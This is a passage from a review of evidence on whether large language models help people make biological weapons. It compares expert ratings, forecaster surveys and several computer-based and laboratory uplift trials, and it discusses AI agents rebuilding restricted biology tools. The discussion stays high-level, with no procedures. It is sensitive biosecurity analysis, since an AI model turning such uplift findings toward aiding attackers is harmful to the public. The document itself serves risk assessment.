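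That statement covers attacks in general, and McCallum said the biological outcome he feared had not occurred. The extremism researcher Farah Pandith welcomed the centre in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), but her example of terrorists using AI was a propaganda video with a computer-generated newsreader.

EconoTimes reports that the centre is based at MI5 and draws on AISI and other agencies. This could fill a gap in the Global Risk Index, because RAND and CLTR can rate what a tool does but cannot see who is trying to use it. MI5 collects intelligence on such actors, and AISI knows what the models can do. It is not yet clear whether the centre will also look at specialised biological tools, which are still a minor part of AISI's published work.

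## How the report's judgments compare with other assessments and trials, 2024 to 2026

CLTR's ratings of uplift were expert judgments, and other researchers soon published their own. They disagreed about who gains most from AI, which tools matter most and how soon the danger would come. From 2025, researchers could also check the judgments against laboratory trials.

### Two sceptical reviews

The first assessment, *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on 13 August 2024, a few weeks after the CLTR report. It judged AI's effect on biological risk so far to be marginal, but CNAS's main concern was close to CLTR's. CNAS warned that LLMs might soon help non-state groups obtain a biological agent, particularly by troubleshooting failed experiments, the area where CLTR gave its highest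 ratings. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because CNAS was describing the tools of 2024, while CLTR was judging what AI could do over the next few years.

CNAS thought states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon. It agreed with Sandbrink that more precise weapons could change this, but called such tools speculative. It suggested licensing a narrow set of biological tools in the long term, if catastrophic capabilities began to appear. It also wanted governments to monitor cloud laboratories, which are companies that run experiments for paying customers. These laboratories complicate CLTR's profiles, which tie each actor to a certain level of facilities and skill, because someone who can hire a laboratory needs less of their own. However, most of these companies screen orders for malicious activity.

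Peppin and colleagues were more critical of the evidence. In December 2024 they said research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage and often speculative, and described biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They reviewed four human studies of LLMs, three of which, including RAND's and OpenAI's, had involved Gryphon Scientific. They asked researchers to analyse the whole risk chain, focus on models built for biology, and run properly controlled experiments.

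CLTR had already done much of the first two. Peppin and colleagues quote a version of the risk chain from a 2020 paper that Nelson co-wrote, and CLTR's March 2024 policy paper dealt only with biological tools. But analysing the whole chain would require success probabilities that nobody could estimate, not just a statement of which stage an LLM helps with. CLTR also didn't run any controlled experiments.

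### The case that the danger had already arrived

In a RAND paper published on 31 December 2025, Brent and McKelvey took the opposite view. They conversed with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. They also argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out a series of complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. From cases like this, they listed what a technical project needs to succeed and argued that an LLM can put those things into words.

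The bomb-maker's success is a good reason not to assume that amateurs can't do difficult practical work. But it is a single case, in chemistry, and we can't infer from it how many people tried and failed. The conversations show that a model could give the right answers to people who knew what to ask and could recognise a good reply, but not whether a beginner could get the same answers and put them into practice.

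### What forecasters expected

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI.

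| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a certain live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards against misuse of models and compulsory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The experts considered the safeguards in one scenario and expected them to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This supports Halstead and others' emphasis on screening, because the experts expected screening to help even if AI had made the laboratory work much easier.

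The figures are rough, however. The experts' median estimate of the risk was higher if AI passed a written test than if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, which would be far more alarming. Medians of different questions need not be consistent, but this ordering is hard to defend. It suggests that the experts were confident AI would raise the risk several-fold but much less sure which capability would do it.

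The experts also misjudged the timing. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the conditional forecast is taken at face value, the experts' estimate for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5 per cent. It would be better to ask first whether an AI that scores highly on the test makes people more capable in a laboratory.

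### Trials on a computer

AI now helps novices a great deal on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with LLMs and with the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did coding tasks, each under only one of these conditions.

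LLM access raised average accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. This is a large effect, with accuracy about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), so they grow faster than the chance itself.

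Novices with LLMs did better than those without on seven of the eight question sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so help with searching was less useful. Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLM. The LLMs often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 per cent and the assisted novices 25 per cent, so the novices were failing to get, or to trust, answers that the models could supply.

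The British government's AI Security Institute found an effect of similar size on a task closer to production. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 54 per cent of the AI group would have, or 2.7 times as many people. The Institute checked a selection of AI-written protocols in a laboratory to confirm that its scoring was sound. It also found that models gave troubleshooting advice up to 90 per cent better than that of human experts, which is good evidence that models have the knowledge CLTR's troubleshooting ratings assume.

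AI companies run similar trials before releasing a model. A table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 trial by Anthropic with an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's result contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial that found no statistically significant difference between novices using its new model, Beam, and novices using an existing one, Kimi K3. Because the trial compared two models, it did not measure uplift over the internet, and both models could still be far more helpful than a search engine.

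### Trials in the laboratory

The laboratory results are much weaker. Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial with the research group Active Site in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading LLMs of the time that lacked the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor or written procedure.

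Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), but too few people finished for the trial to show whether LLMs helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

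The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with LLMs and 55.3 per cent without. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely, though there may be none, and a tenfold gain from those models looks very unlikely.

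Two smaller trials gave mixed results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a routine three-day procedure to ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time, and participants who got stuck received help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists in its comparison table an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic in 2025 that found no evidence of uplift.

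The AI Security Institute's internal studies sound more alarming. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the Institute as finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. That is compatible with the Massachusetts trial, where a few novices succeeded with LLMs and a few succeeded without them. Measuring uplift requires knowing how many succeeded in each group, and the Institute said only that it aimed to release more of these results later.

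The Massachusetts result surprised people who had followed AI's scores on written tests. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the LLM group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would pass written tests, but overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. One of the trial's senior authors wrote for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial also established how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

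### Why gains may not reach the bench

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language and can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. The second is that novices may use the models poorly. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph to the model, although this is an obvious way to get help with an experiment. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed much.

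Physical skill is another likely reason. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Volunteers in an early version of the Los Alamos study used a ChatGPT model with video and audio, and repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues then switched to text, though some users complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

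A reanalysis in November 2026 challenged the idea that poor manual skill was the main problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the chat logs and notebooks from the Massachusetts trial for SecureBio and RAND. One task began with choosing the right materials and the right method for combining them, which required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several sets and then used the wrong ones. By Rodriguez and colleagues' count, only 29 people began their last attempt with the right materials and method, and 12 of them succeeded.

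This raises the apparent success rate of the manual work from 12 in 56, or 21 per cent, to as much as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because those who solved the puzzle were probably the more able participants. But bad advice from the models was clearly part of the problem, and newer models can correct that even if novices' manual skills don't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

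The week before, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had made a broader version of the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They wrote that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. The Massachusetts trial gives this some support. Its designers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, but more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. Fewer completed the core tasks, and the trial did not test obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the steps into one project.

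CLTR's claim of "significant" uplift for novices is therefore hard to judge. The laboratory evidence from mid-2025 is against a large multiple, but slightly favours a noticeable improvement in dealing with failed experiments. The models in the trial are also now well over a year old. According to METR, companies released four new leading models while the trial was running, and preparing it took a team of four more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, about the same as developing a major biology test, so the shortage is mainly of people who can run such trials. METR recommends running one roughly every six months.

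### The people who may gain most

CLTR expected people with doctorates to gain considerably from AI's scientific reasoning, and later reviewers found this plausible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the size of the uplift may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. Hong and colleagues similarly contrasted their novices with trained researchers who had worked successfully with AI "co-scientists".

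The public laboratory trials have tested novices. METR explains that experts are busy and harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Trials that come close to real weapons work also need much stricter oversight. This gap is serious because even a small gain from AI could matter for people who are already close to succeeding, and the novice trials cannot show whether such a gain exists.

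OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, provided some indirect evidence by testing whether GPT-5 could improve a routine laboratory method. Over several rounds, the model proposed changes, analysed the results and tried again, and it introduced a new mechanism to make the method more efficient. The test shows that an LLM can contribute ideas that work in the laboratory when the experiments are done competently, but it did not compare people with and without AI.

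Anthropic's reports of actual misuse also point towards trained users. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, the company described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported dangerous work. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users hid which countries they were in while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Five cases are too few to show who gains most, and a company may notice a scientist's specialised questions more easily than a beginner's vague ones. But the cases do show that the skilled users in CLTR's profiles are not just hypothetical.

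### Biological tools and the agents that run them

The working AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria have weakened the doubts Peppin and colleagues had about the biological tools of 2024. By August 2026 such research was moving faster than the rules for it, according to Pappas's *Scientific American* article *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* The work still required trained scientists and a proper laboratory, which fits CLTR's judgment that biological tools mainly help sophisticated users. It also makes it more pressing than in 2024 to ask what the worst outcome is that those users could cause.

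Who belongs to that group depends on how hard the tools are to use. Moulange expects that AI agents, which are LLMs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, could run the tools for users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a model can be more capable when other software lets it plan and call on other programs. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that agents could locate the data for a biological design task from general instructions, which normally takes specialist computing skills. They still struggled to complete the design, often because they put the parts together in the wrong order.

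Agents could also undermine attempts to keep risky tools private. Some developers publish a paper about a tool but withhold its software or data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute and SecureBio introduced a test of whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from the limited information available. The Institute, which describes the test in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), expects agents to get better at this. If they do, a developer who wants to restrict a dangerous tool will have to consider how much the paper reveals, as well as who can download the software.
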